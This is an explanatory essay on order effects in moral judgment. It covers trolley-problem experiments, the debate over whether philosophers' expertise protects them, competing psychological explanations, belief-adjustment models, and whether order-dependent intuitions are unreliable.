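Rini thinks these experiments do not test philosophical expertise properly, because philosophers already know the cases. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's (2015) reply to his critics, she imagines someone asking Peter Singer at a conference whether it is consistent to save a drowning child nearby but give nothing to relieve global poverty. Singer has written about this for more than forty years, so he would remember his answer rather than work it out, and the question he was asked just before would not affect it.

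Philosophers who know the trolley problem should be in a similar position. Even if order influenced their first reaction years ago, they could now report the view they came to hold, so the order of cases in a new survey should have no effect. Rini argues that because it did have an effect, we need to explain why before anyone can draw conclusions about expertise. This argument assumes only that people remember what they think about familiar questions, not that philosophers' intuitions are reliable.

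Rini considers four explanations. Some participants might have lied about their qualifications or never studied these cases. Some might have answered too carelessly to recognize the cases. Some might have recognized them but never formed an opinion. And some might have opinions that change from one occasion to another. She argues that only the last could threaten the expertise defence, and only if those philosophers wrongly believe that their opinions are stable.

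In his reply, Schwitzgebel made a good case against dishonesty and carelessness, and Rini agreed that both were unlikely. Most of the philosophers in the 2012 study had answered within days of the emails to their departments, and their median response times of 40 and 34 seconds were long enough to read a short case and think about it a little. The 2015 study also included instructions to reflect, which make carelessness even less plausible.

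The possibility that many philosophers had no settled opinion is harder to dismiss. Rini cites an internet survey that gave professional philosophers a wide range of answers to choose from on the trolley problem. Only 48% simply accepted either diverting the trolley or leaving it alone. The others leaned one way or chose another answer, such as that there is no fact of the matter. The 2012 study's question about the doctrine had no "undecided" option, so a philosopher who normally declines to take sides had to pick an answer, and her choice may be weak evidence of how she does philosophy.

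Rini also argues that unstable opinions do no harm as long as philosophers know about them. John Rawls thought moral theory should rest on considered judgments, which people make with confidence and hold steadily over time. A philosopher who knows that she wavers about Switch will not treat her latest reaction as a considered judgment. People may have some ability to notice when they are wavering. In an experiment with non-philosophers, Jennifer Cole Wright (2010) found that order had less influence on the judgments people were more confident about.

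The 2015 data count against this defence, since philosophers who said their opinions had been stable showed order effects as large as the others did. Schwitzgebel concluded that they mostly could not tell whether their opinions were stable. Rini objected that a professional might not like to call her own opinions unstable, especially if nobody has told her that instability is acceptable on a hard question. The "stable" group may therefore have included too many philosophers whose opinions shifted.

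She proposed testing the same philosophers at two different times, asking how confident they were, allowing them to say they had no settled view, and checking whether their confident answers stayed the same. This would be a much better test of whether philosophers can rely on the judgments they actually use. Until someone runs it, the 2015 result shows that philosophers' claims to have stable opinions are poor evidence that order won't affect them, but it does not show that no philosopher has a stable opinion.

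Rini is also right that these studies do not show an effect in every philosopher. The gap between 70% and 28% means that order affected at least 42% of them, though Rini treats 42% as the total. More could have been affected, because any shifts towards the doctrine would cancel out shifts away from it in the percentages. The safer gap of 16 points, between 62% and 46%, likewise gives a minimum of only 16%. A philosopher cannot tell from either gap whether she is among those affected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would expect leading authorities on the trolley problem, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, to be immune, but they have not found a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

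### Do philosophers resist other irrelevant factors?

The framing problems in the 2015 study, about a disease and a nuclear meltdown, also tested whether philosophers have a general ability to ignore what is irrelevant. In these problems, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about people dying, and 32% chose it when the wording was about people being saved. This gap was slightly larger than the one for other academics, so philosophers had no advantage here.

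Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, tested whether moral judgments depend on who performs the action. Lay people were more likely to think that someone else was obliged to act in Switch than that they themselves were. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern. This looked like more evidence against the expertise defence until a larger study failed to find the effect in either group.

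In that larger study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) gave moral philosophers and lay people five moral problems, each with wording or context designed to push the answers up or down. In one, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that he should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved, while others read that it would result in the fisherman being killed.

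Across all five problems, philosophers and lay people both gave different answers depending on the presentation. The effect was larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the individual problems, only a framing problem like those in the 2015 study clearly affected philosophers. That problem also affected lay people, and so did the wording of the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann took the shark case as a sign that philosophers do better in some situations, but conceded, when a reader asked, that the result for lay people would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. The shark case is weak evidence of an advantage, since an effect can be significant in one group but not the other even when it is the same size in both.

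Earlier, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) tested irrelevant options, extra choices that should not change how the original ones compare. Horvath and Wiegmann count these among the influences to which moral philosophers have proved susceptible. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, Fisher, Engelhardt and Herbelot reached a similar result about language. They found some evidence that philosophers differ from lay people in their command of concepts, but philosophers were no less prone to the bias tested.

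Horvath and Wiegmann presented their five problems in the same sequence to everyone, so their experiment could not have detected an order effect. Their results suggest that expertise may protect people against some influences and not others, and that each influence has to be tested separately. Tests so far have found no clear protection against the effect of order in trolley cases.

The two studies by Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still the main evidence on order effects in professional philosophers, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since 2022. *The influence of philosophical training on the evaluation of philosophical cases* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel, 2023) followed students over time to see whether training changes their intuitions. Unlike a comparison of professors, that design can separate the effect of training from differences in who chooses to study philosophy.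 But the participants were undergraduates, so the study does not replicate the earlier work on professionals.

It is also uncertain how much order affects philosophy outside experiments. Michael Otsuka suggested in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that philosophers might accept diverting the trolley in Loop only because Thomson introduced that case alongside Switch. He once gave undergraduates the footbridge case and then a similar looping case, before they had seen Switch, and most of those who offered an opinion condemned the action in both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published trolley problem papers and seen no strong relationship between the order in which authors present cases and the views they defend. But authors usually know their conclusions before they arrange their examples, so the order in a paper may reveal little about the order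 in which they first thought about the cases.

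## Why does what comes first change the later verdict?

No single theory explains all the order effects in moral judgment. When people judge one case after another, the best-tested explanation is that the first case makes them notice either the killing or the saving in the second, if the second can be seen both ways. When people hear several arguments in turn, the leading model is that they adjust their opinion after each one, which often gives the last argument more weight. Several findings fit neither explanation, and researchers have hardly studied the order of moral arguments.

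### A wish to be consistent

People's desire for their verdicts to match may explain part of the order effect, but not all of it. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to kill one person to save five may not want to approve of the next action with the same result. This could explain why people judge Switch more strictly after condemning Push. But the same desire should also make people more lenient about Push after approving of Switch, and their judgments of Push hardly change.

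Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested in 2012 that people want to be consistent but hold some verdicts more strongly than others. Push provokes a stronger reaction than Switch, so when the two verdicts conflict, people change their verdict on Switch. On this account, whichever verdict people are less sure of should be the one that changes.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, tested this by changing how many people the action would save. With three people at stake, Push was near the bottom of their 1 to 6 scale of approval. With 1,000 at stake, the average rating when judged first rose to 3.08 for Push, close to the midpoint of 3.5, and to 4.94 for Switch. If people are less sure of verdicts near the middle, order should now have affected Push more than Switch. Instead, Switch fell to 3.66 when it followed Push, while Push rose only to 3.37 when it followed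 Switch, a change that could easily be due to chance.

This result is a problem for the revised explanation, but the researchers inferred people's confidence from where their ratings fell on the scale and did not ask how sure they were. Someone who gives a middling rating can be quite sure that the action is borderline.

The first case can also affect the verdict on the next one when people don't give a verdict on the first. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, Wiegmann and Okan (2012) had some participants read Push without rating it. These participants then rated Switch about as low as people who had rated both. They may have judged Push silently, but they were not trying to be consistent with an answer they had already given.

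### Emotion left over from the first case

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues have argued that moral judgment draws on both automatic emotion and slower reasoning. On this dual-process theory, Push provokes an aversion that most people act on, while Switch leads them to compare the numbers. If Push comes first, the aversion may linger and make Switch seem worse. If Switch comes first, having compared the numbers does not prevent the aversion to Push. This explanation correctly predicts the asymmetry, which a wish for consistency alone would not.

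It also predicts that other upsetting material lowers ratings of Switch. Wiegmann and Okan gave some people a story about a brother and sister who have sex, and others a news report about parents who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child in an online game. Switch averaged 4.02 when people judged it alone and 3.28 after Push, but neither story changed its rating.

In another experiment, Wiegmann and Okan varied whether pushing the man would save nobody, three people or 100 people. People who first read the version that saved nobody rated Switch at 4.26, about the same as the 4.40 it received alone, even though killing a man for nothing is presumably at least as upsetting as killing him to save others. The versions that saved three or 100 people both lowered Switch's rating. A story about a surgeon who kills a healthy person for organs also lowered it, though less than Push did.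 Wiegmann and Okan concluded that the first case has to trade some lives for others, and not just be unpleasant, to affect Switch.

Researchers also dispute whether emotion explains why people react differently to Push and Switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann cite two studies from 2013, one of them by Horne and Powell, which concluded that it does not. Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, cite a later paper by Horne and Powell for the claim that Push produces stronger emotional responses. Both claims could be true if Push upsets people more but their emotions do not determine their verdict. The experiments with the unpleasant stories and the pointless push are better evidence against the emotional explanation because they test the order effect itself.

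### Salience

A third possibility is that the first case draws attention to a feature that people would otherwise overlook in the second. Lanteri and colleagues suggested that Push highlights a single person's right not to be harmed, and that people then notice the same right in Switch. In 1979, in research on analogies, Andrew Ortony proposed more generally that a feature carries over more easily from a case where it stands out to one where it does not. Killing stands out more in Push than in Switch, so Push should affect Switch more than Switch affects Push.

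Wiegmann and Waldmann object that this explanation is too flexible, because researchers who know which case affected the other can always name a feature that was more prominent in the first. Why the effect does not run the other way is also unclear. Most people who judge Switch first seem to give priority to the three people's claim to be rescued from the main track, but this does not make them more favourable to Push. Wiegmann and Okan's attempts to bring the value of saving more lives to mind, described earlier, did not change verdicts on Push either.

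The pointless push makes killing very prominent, yet it doesn't change judgments about Switch. A defender could reply that the relevant feature is killing one person to save others, but would then need a way to identify such features before seeing the results.

### Causal model theory

Wiegmann and Waldmann try to explain why an earlier case changes the verdict on a later one by comparing moral cases to an ambiguous drawing of an object with prongs. Most people see four prongs, but they see three if they have just looked at a similar drawing that clearly has three. The clear drawing has this effect because the ambiguous one allows both readings.

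Whether a moral case has two readings depends on its causal paths, the chains of cause and effect that lead from the action to each outcome. In Switch, one path leads from diverting the train to saving the group, and another leads to the death on the side track. Push has only one path, on which the man's death comes before the rescue. A reader can think about the push and the death without thinking about the rescue, but cannot trace how the push saves anyone without thinking about the death. The researchers therefore call Switch ambiguous and Push unambiguous.

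When Push comes first, the theory describes these steps:

1. The reader condemns Push because her attention is on the path from the push to the man's death.
2. She reads Switch, which resembles Push, and matches this path to the one that leads from the lever to the death on the side track.
3. The rescue is on a separate path in Switch, so she can concentrate on the death while the rescue fades into the background.
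4. Diverting the train now looks more like killing someone than saving a group, and she rates it lower.

When a participant reads Switch first, she focuses on the causal path from the lever to the rescue. Push has no matching path, because its only path to the rescue runs through the death. She therefore judges Push as she would have judged it alone.

The theory predicts an order effect only when the path that stands out in the first case matches one that can stand out in the second, and people normally rate the two cases differently. The more those ratings normally differ, the bigger the effect should be.

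To test whether order changes how people interpret a case, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked them to rate the action from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while Push averaged about 2.5 in both positions. People therefore saw Switch as closer to killing after Push, as the theory predicts. But in this experiment the researchers did not also ask whether the action should be done, so the result does not show that the changed interpretation caused the lower approval. People might have become stricter for another reason and described the action to match.

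Another test used PosPush, a reversed version of Push. Three people are on the track, and their bodies would stop the train before it reached one person further along. Someone can push the three to safety, but the train will then kill the one. Most people approve of pushing them. The rescue and the death lie on a single path, with the rescue first. According to the theory, Push and PosPush should not affect each other, because a different part of the path stands out in each case and these parts cannot be matched.

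Order made little difference among the 138 people whose answers the researchers kept. Push averaged 2.08 when it came first and 2.20 after PosPush, while PosPush averaged 4.27 and 4.34 in the two orders. This is hard to reconcile with the other explanations. PosPush is only moderately popular, so either lingering aversion or a strong verdict on Push should have lowered its rating. It also involves the same number of lives as Push, which should matter to someone trying to treat equal outcomes equally.

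Under the theory, an earlier case can also raise the rating of Switch. Switch averaged 4.28 when it came first and 4.69 after PosPush, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test for the predicted increase. The evidence that a well-liked case can improve verdicts on Switch is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Push can worsen them.

To test whether the effect depended on trains, Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote an ambiguous and an unambiguous version of three other stories. In one story, poisonous gas threatens three hospital patients. In one version, a bystander can redirect the gas through the ventilation into another patient's room; in the other, he can drag in a patient whose rare blood type lets him absorb it through his skin. The other stories were about a fire and a shark. Ratings of the ambiguous versions fell from 3.87 when they came first to 3.33 when they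 came second, while ratings of the unambiguous ones barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.69. The ambiguous versions fell by about half a point whether the earlier case came from the same story or a different one, so people seem to carry over part of a verdict even when the stories differ.

The weakest part of the theory is its claim that nothing transfers from Switch to Push. In five comparisons in Wiegmann and Waldmann's experiments, Push or a case with the same structure followed a case that people rated more favorably. The later case's rating rose slightly in all five, though never significantly. In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested far more people and found a similar small shift in Push and a larger one in Drop, which people rated less bad after Switch. Around 700 people judged Drop, so chance is unlikely to explain its shift.

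Drop has the same causal structure as Push, so the theory predicts that seeing Switch first should not make people judge Drop more favorably. The shifts in that study were smallest for Push and largest for Switch, which suggests that the effect varies by degree, with judgments shifting more when people condemn a case less strongly. This pattern is closer to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's explanation, but their explanation does not easily account for PosPush or the cases that save 1,000 people. More than one process may be at work, with causal structure producing most of the asymmetry and a weaker wish for consistency producing the small shifts in Push and Drop.

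### Replacing people with teacups

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023; in print 2025) compared the emotional explanation with causal model theory in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* by removing as much emotion as possible. The order effect should then disappear if emotion drives it, but remain if causal structure drives it and that structure is still present.

They first repeated the usual experiment with Switch and Push and found the usual result, with ratings of Switch 0.60 standard deviations lower after Push and ratings of Push unchanged. They then replaced Push with a case like Drop, in which the agent opens a trapdoor by remote control. The difference between people's ratings of the two cases was larger when Switch came first, and the researchers counted this as an order effect without strong emotion. But this experiment is weak evidence against the emotional explanation,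 because neither case's own rating changed significantly with its position, and the thought of dropping someone in front of a train also provokes emotion.

A cleaner test uses two stories about teacups. In one, a toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can pull a lever that diverts it towards one cup. In the other, a toy truck is about to hit the cups, and someone can stop it only by throwing a cup at it, which will break that cup. The stories have the same causal structures as Switch and Push, but nobody gets hurt.

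The effect of order depended on the question. When 333 people judged whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no detectable difference, although they thought throwing a cup broke the rule more clearly than diverting the train did. When 311 others judged whether he should do it, they approved less of diverting the train after reading about throwing a cup (d = 0.45) and more of throwing a cup after reading about diverting the train (d = 0.27).

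The researchers also checked whether order generally has less effect on questions about rules. In the ordinary trolley cases, people who had read Push first were somewhat more likely to say that diverting the train broke the rule "do not kill". This effect just missed significance. It was smaller than the effect on whether the person should act (0.29 against 0.69 standard deviations), but the difference between the two was not significant. The type of question therefore doesn't convincingly explain why order made no difference to judgments about the teacup rule.

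The table compares what three of the explanations predict with what happened. Salience is missing because it makes no definite prediction until someone specifies which feature should stand out.

| Sequence | Wish for consistency | Leftover emotion | Causal model theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, then Switch | Switch falls | Switch falls | Switch falls | Switch fell |
| Switch, then Push | Push rises | No change | No change | Little or no change |
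| Upsetting story, then Switch | No change | Switch falls | No change | No change |
| Push, then PosPush | PosPush falls | PosPush falls | No change | No change |
| Teacup cases, both orders ("should he?") | Both change | No change | Only the lever case changes | Both changed |

Mihailov and colleagues say that their results support causal model theory overall. The results do support it over the emotional explanation, but both theories have trouble explaining the teacup results. The researchers suggest that causal paths may matter less with objects, because objects have no rights and people can just count what breaks. This could explain why order had no effect on judgments about the rule, but not why it affected both cases when participants were asked what the person should do.

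The researchers call the symmetric effect a puzzle. One possibility they mention is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and don't move far enough from it when giving the next. A wish to be consistent would also produce effects in both directions. Perhaps this wish normally affects answers in trolley cases too, but people feel too strongly about Push for it to have much influence there. These explanations are speculative, and the researchers want the experiment repeated before anyone relies on the symmetric result.

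### Other results that do not fit

Causal model theory does not obviously explain why the pointless push leaves ratings of Switch unchanged. The path from the push to the death stands out at least as much as in the ordinary case, Switch has a matching path, and people normally rate the two cases very differently. The theory therefore seems to predict that ratings of Switch should fall. Wiegmann and Waldmann could reply that their theory is about dilemmas, and killing someone for nothing is not a dilemma. But they would still have to explain why the lack of a benefit stops people from matching the paths.

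The legal verdicts that shifted away from an earlier case are even harder to explain. A wish for consistency, leftover emotion and matching causal paths should all pull the second verdict towards the first. Salience could explain a shift away, since reading about sailors who drew lots might make the unfairness of a secret killing easier to see. But salience could explain a shift in either direction, which is the problem Wiegmann and Waldmann identified.

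Causal model theory also doesn't explain why people condemn Push when they see it alone. It starts from such verdicts and predicts how they will change, so a researcher has to find out how people judge a new case in isolation before predicting whether order will affect that judgment. The theory covers only physical harm. Wiegmann and Waldmann expect causal structure to matter for lying, cheating or disobedience too, but acknowledge that little is known about these cases.

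### How arguments change a running opinion

The most influential model of how the order of arguments affects an opinion is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It describes someone who meets evidence one piece at a time and adjusts her opinion after each piece. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, the same piece of opposing evidence reduces her belief more when that belief is stronger.

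*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the rule as follows, with the multiplication written out:

C_new = C_old + w × (s − R)

C is how strongly the person believes a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The strength of an argument considered alone is s, and R is the point at which an argument counts as neutral. In the version for judging a single claim, s runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), and R is 0. The weight w equals the current belief for an opposing argument and 1 minus the current belief for a supporting one. These weights assume that people are fully sensitive to both kinds of argument, though Hogarth and Einhorn also allowed sensitivity to each kind to vary.

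With these weights, an argument changes a belief more when the belief has further to move in the argument's direction. An opposing argument of strength −0.5 halves the person's current belief, and a supporting argument of strength +0.5 closes half the remaining distance to certainty.

Suppose the woman from the opening example is undecided about whether diverting the trolley is right, so her belief starts at 0.5. She hears one argument of +0.5 and one of −0.5. If the supporting argument comes first, her belief rises to

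0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The opposing argument then acts on this higher belief and lowers it to

0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = 0.375

If the opposing argument comes first, her belief falls to 0.25. The supporting argument then has more room to work, and she ends at

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
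| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

She hears equally strong arguments in both orders but ends up leaning towards whichever side spoke last. This is a recency effect.

The size of the gap does not depend on where she starts. If the supporting argument has strength a and the opposing one has strength −b, the two final beliefs are

for, then against: (C + (1 − C)a)(1 − b)

against, then for: C(1 − b) + (1 − C(1 − b))a

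Subtracting the first from the second leaves a × b, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Strong opposing arguments therefore produce a larger order effect than weak ones. The effect shrinks in proportion if she is less than fully sensitive to either side.

Two arguments for the same side produce no order effect in this model. With supporting arguments of 0.5 and 0.2, her belief goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.8 if she hears the 0.5 argument first, and from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.8 if she hears the 0.2 argument first.

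McKenzie and colleagues (2002) modified the model so that an argument might have to be better than neutral to count as support. If this threshold, R, were 0.2, a supporting argument with a strength of only 0.1 would lower a belief of 0.5 to 0.45. A listener may react this way if she takes a poor argument as a sign that there are no better ones.

### When does the first or the last argument weigh more?

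The example assumes that the person updates her opinion after every argument. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) say the model predicts a strong recency effect when information conflicts and no order effect when it all points the same way.

Hogarth and Einhorn also thought that the result depends on when people have to answer. If they give an opinion after each item in a short series, the last item should weigh more, which is a recency effect. If they answer only at the end, and the items are few and simple, they are more likely to form an overall impression around the early ones, which produces a primacy effect. With complicated material, they may update their opinion after each item even if they answer only at the end, which produces a recency effect again. In a long series, they become less responsive to new items, which favours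 the early ones.

A reflection assistant that asks "What do you think now?" after each argument could therefore change which argument has the most influence, even if the arguments and their order stay the same.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested part of the model. When people received conflicting evidence, later items had more influence, especially when the items differed more in strength and direction, as the multiplication above would suggest. People still showed the effect after training designed to help them understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who gather evidence about a company's accounts in stages.

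An auditor tries to find out whether a claim about the accounts is true. It is less clear that a moral opinion works like a probability, or that people can rate the strength of an argument about killing without considering their verdict on the case. The model may still describe how moral opinions change, but these experiments do not show that.

### Evidence as a story

Research on juries suggests that order can matter in a way the belief-adjustment model leaves out. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) gave mock jurors the evidence from a murder trial. They presented each side's evidence either in the order the events had happened or grouped by witness, as in an ordinary trial, which broke up the sequence of events.

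| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Jurors favoured the side whose evidence was easier to follow as a story. Pennington and Hastie argued that jurors build an account of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best, rather than simply adding up pieces of evidence. This is a problem for the belief-adjustment model, which treats each item separately. Most of one side's evidence points in the same direction, so under that model the order in which it is presented should make little difference.

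The effect comes from how well each side's evidence fits together, not from which side speaks first or last. A guide could therefore favour one moral position by presenting it as a connected argument and scattering the other side's points, even if both sides had equal space. But the jurors were working out what had happened, and many moral disagreements remain when everyone accepts the same facts. We don't know whether a connected presentation has as much influence on those disagreements.

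### Arguments about Switch and Push

Corral and Rutchick's four experiments come closer to moral argument. Each of the 3,635 participants judged only Switch or only Push, so an earlier case could not influence them. In the first two experiments, participants read eight arguments against the verdict most people give, eight for it, or four of each. They ticked the arguments they were considering and then rated the action from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). A control group judged the case without reading any arguments.

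Arguments against diverting the trolley lowered ratings of Switch in both experiments, and the mixture lowered them by a similar amount. Arguments for diverting it made no detectable difference. Ratings of Push were harder to influence, and arguments for pushing the man raised them significantly in only one of the four experiments.

Perhaps people had already thought of the arguments that supported their first reaction, so reading them added little. Those who read the mixture also ticked more arguments for the usual verdict than against it, about two of the four compared with 1.6. If this explanation is right, a person has already begun to make a case for her own reaction before a guide presents its first argument.

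The other two experiments varied the timing. Some people read arguments against the usual verdict and answered at once, some waited two minutes before reading them, and some waited two minutes between reading and answering. The averages for Switch were as follows.

| Sequence before the verdict on Switch | Third experiment | Fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 4.38 | 4.34 |
| Wait, then arguments | 4.38 | 4.27 |
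| Arguments, then wait | 3.94 | 3.73 |

Waiting without any arguments had no effect. Waiting after the arguments made people less favourable to diverting the trolley than waiting before them, although the difference was only marginal in the third experiment. Corral and Rutchick suggest that people used the pause to think the arguments over. In an earlier experiment consistent with this, Paxton and colleagues (2012) gave people a strong or a weak argument defending incest between two siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had to reflect on it for two minutes.

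These results are about when a person has time to think, not which side's case should come first. People who read the mixture of arguments saw them in random order, and the researchers did not compare people by which side they read first. There is therefore very little direct evidence on how the order of moral arguments affects verdicts. A proper test would give people the same opposing arguments in both orders, ask some for a verdict after each argument and others only at the end, and compare their final verdicts.

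## Is a verdict that depends on order a mistake?

An order effect shows that some people would have judged a case differently in another order, but it doesn't show which of the two verdicts is wrong. Those people may have been reasonable, because they may have learned something from the first case that applies to the second. Learning may explain part of the effect in the trolley experiments, but probably not all of it.

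### From order effects to unreliability

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argues that order effects and similar influences leave many moral intuitions without justification unless something else supports them. As Beaulieu (2009) notes, he understands an intuition as a strong, immediate moral belief. The woman who reads Switch and at once thinks it acceptable to divert the vehicle has one. He also uses "framing effect" broadly, for effects of order as well as wording. His argument has five steps:

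1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they need to confirm those intuitions by inference from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. Moral intuitions in those circumstances therefore have no justification without such confirmation.

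The second step relies on the claim that order is morally irrelevant. What someone read a minute earlier can't affect whether it is right to divert the vehicle. If a person condemns diverting it after reading Push but would otherwise have approved, one of those verdicts must be wrong.

The conclusion implies that the woman can't rely on her verdict about Switch just because it seems obvious to her, not that any particular verdict is false. This challenges moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from others. Other support for her verdict is also hard to find. She would probably appeal to a principle or a similar case, but people often defend principles by appealing to cases, and other cases raise the same doubt.

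### How often does order decide the verdict?

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that an influence on intuitions makes them unreliable only if it is strong enough. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, but they can still trust most of what they see. She therefore asks how likely it is that a frame determines a belief, meaning that the person would have formed a contrary belief if the frame alone had been different. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified, but he had not calculated the chance of error from the experiments.

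In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), Nick lies to a buyer to hide that the car he is selling comes from a year with a manufacturing defect. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend, in that order or the reverse. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% judged lying to the friend worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend. Demaree-Cotton subtracts the second percentage from the first and infers a 22% chance that order determined a random participant's answer, and a 78% chance that it did not.

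She repeated this for studies of order, wording and who performs the action. Across the 30 effects she counted as significant, an average of 80% of people would have given the same answer under the other frame. The figure was below 70% for only four effects, three of them from the small Göttingen series. She thinks 80% is probably enough for a belief to be justified until someone finds a reason against it. Framing may affect everyday moral beliefs even less, because research outside ethics suggests that it has less effect on strongly held attitudes.

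However, the subtraction gives only a minimum, as it did for the philosophers' endorsements of the Doctrine of the Double Effect, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody changes against the general trend. Without that assumption, if p% agree in one order and q% in the other, the percentage who would change their answer can be anything from the difference between p and q up to the smaller of p + q and 200 − p − q. The table gives this range for four results, ignoring sampling error.

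| Judgment | Agreement in the two orders | Minimum who would change | Maximum who would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Killing as a means and as a side effect are equally bad or good (2012 study) | 70% and 54% | 16% | 76% |
| Karl should divert the train (Göttingen) | 68% and 32% | 36% | 100% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable (Italian students) | 46% and 48% | 2% | 94% |

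The maximums are not realistic estimates. It would be very strange if order changed 94% of verdicts on Push and the changes almost exactly cancelled out, but a comparison between two groups cannot rule this out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) make this objection to earlier research in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people different frames, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

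Stability is also different from accuracy. Suppose a question has one correct answer and order determines how 20 people in 100 answer it. If half of them see each order, on average 10 of those 20 will be wrong, so order causes fewer errors than the 20% figure suggests. The other 80 would give the same answer in either order, but they could all be wrong for some other reason. Demaree-Cotton's 20% is therefore not directly comparable to Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, which is a probability of error.

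Individuals can also differ greatly from her average. She recognizes this, but thinks the average is appropriate because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame has influenced them. A person who uses a reflection assistant can look back at the conversation and see which case came first. In the Göttingen series, 68 of every 100 people who started with Push thought Karl should not divert the train. On Demaree-Cotton's assumptions, 36 of those 68, or 53%, would have approved in the other order, while those who approved even after Push would not have changed their answer. The groups were small, so the 53% is very rough, but someone who knows the order may have much more or much less reason for doubt than the average suggests.

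The calculation also counts only people whose answer would change. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can still cause problems by changing how strong an intuition is. Someone whose approval of Switch goes from firm to hesitant still approves. But if that verdict conflicts with a principle as she seeks reflective equilibrium, she may now give up the verdict, where before she would have given up the principle.

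Several influences may also act on the same judgment. If three independent influences each determined 20% of answers, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, would escape all of them. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and replies that nobody had tested how such influences combine. It is also unclear whether these influences affect everyone some of the time or some people almost every time. She suspects something in between.

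The philosopher Joshua May has likewise argued that framing effects are too small and too rare to undermine moral beliefs. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing effects would be a problem even if he were right. Demaree-Cotton's calculation answers the claim that any order effect makes an intuition unreliable. But it averages over many different judgments, so it is not very reassuring about a case like Switch, where order can reverse the majority view.

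### Could the first case teach something?

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, question whether earlier cases are irrelevant. Order has no bearing on whether an action is right, but the cases someone has already considered can affect what she has reason to believe about it. They distinguish two kinds of order effect. In an updating effect, people judge each case as they reach it, so those who reach a particular case second have seen more than those who reach it first. In a genuine ordering effect, order changes people's judgments even though everyone has seen all the cases before judging. They think an updating effect alone gives no reason to call a judgment unreliable.

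One of Thomson's later cases shows how seeing one case could give people a reason to judge the next differently. In this version, the bystander can also save the five by diverting the trolley onto herself. A reader may think that she is not required to give up her own life, and then wonder what entitles her to give up someone else's. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Ezio Di Nucci reported that when people saw this case first, the usual intuition that the bystander may divert the trolley onto another person disappeared. They may have been responding to a good argument. If so, their verdict on the ordinary case would be the better one, and people who saw that case first would have missed a relevant consideration.

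Horne and Livengood also discuss an experiment in which Horne and other colleagues used Transplant, a dilemma about killing for organs, to change how strongly people agreed with a moral belief. The researchers hid the belief and the dilemma among others and labelled only the ends of the scale, so participants could not easily remember their first rating and adjust it. The result is evidence that a case can change what people believe and not only how they fill in a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the new belief is better.

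Researchers can test whether learning explains the order effect. If considering Push helps people learn something true about Switch, those who see Switch first should revise their verdict on it after seeing Push. Once people have seen both cases, their verdicts should then be the same on average, whichever case came first.

The experiment by Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull described earlier comes close to this test. When people who had started with Switch could revise their rating after reading Push, they closed about 40% of the gap between the two orders. Learning could explain that part, but about 60% remained when everyone had the same information. These shares are not an exact measure of learning, because some people may have seen a reason to change and been reluctant to admit it, while others may have changed only to look consistent.

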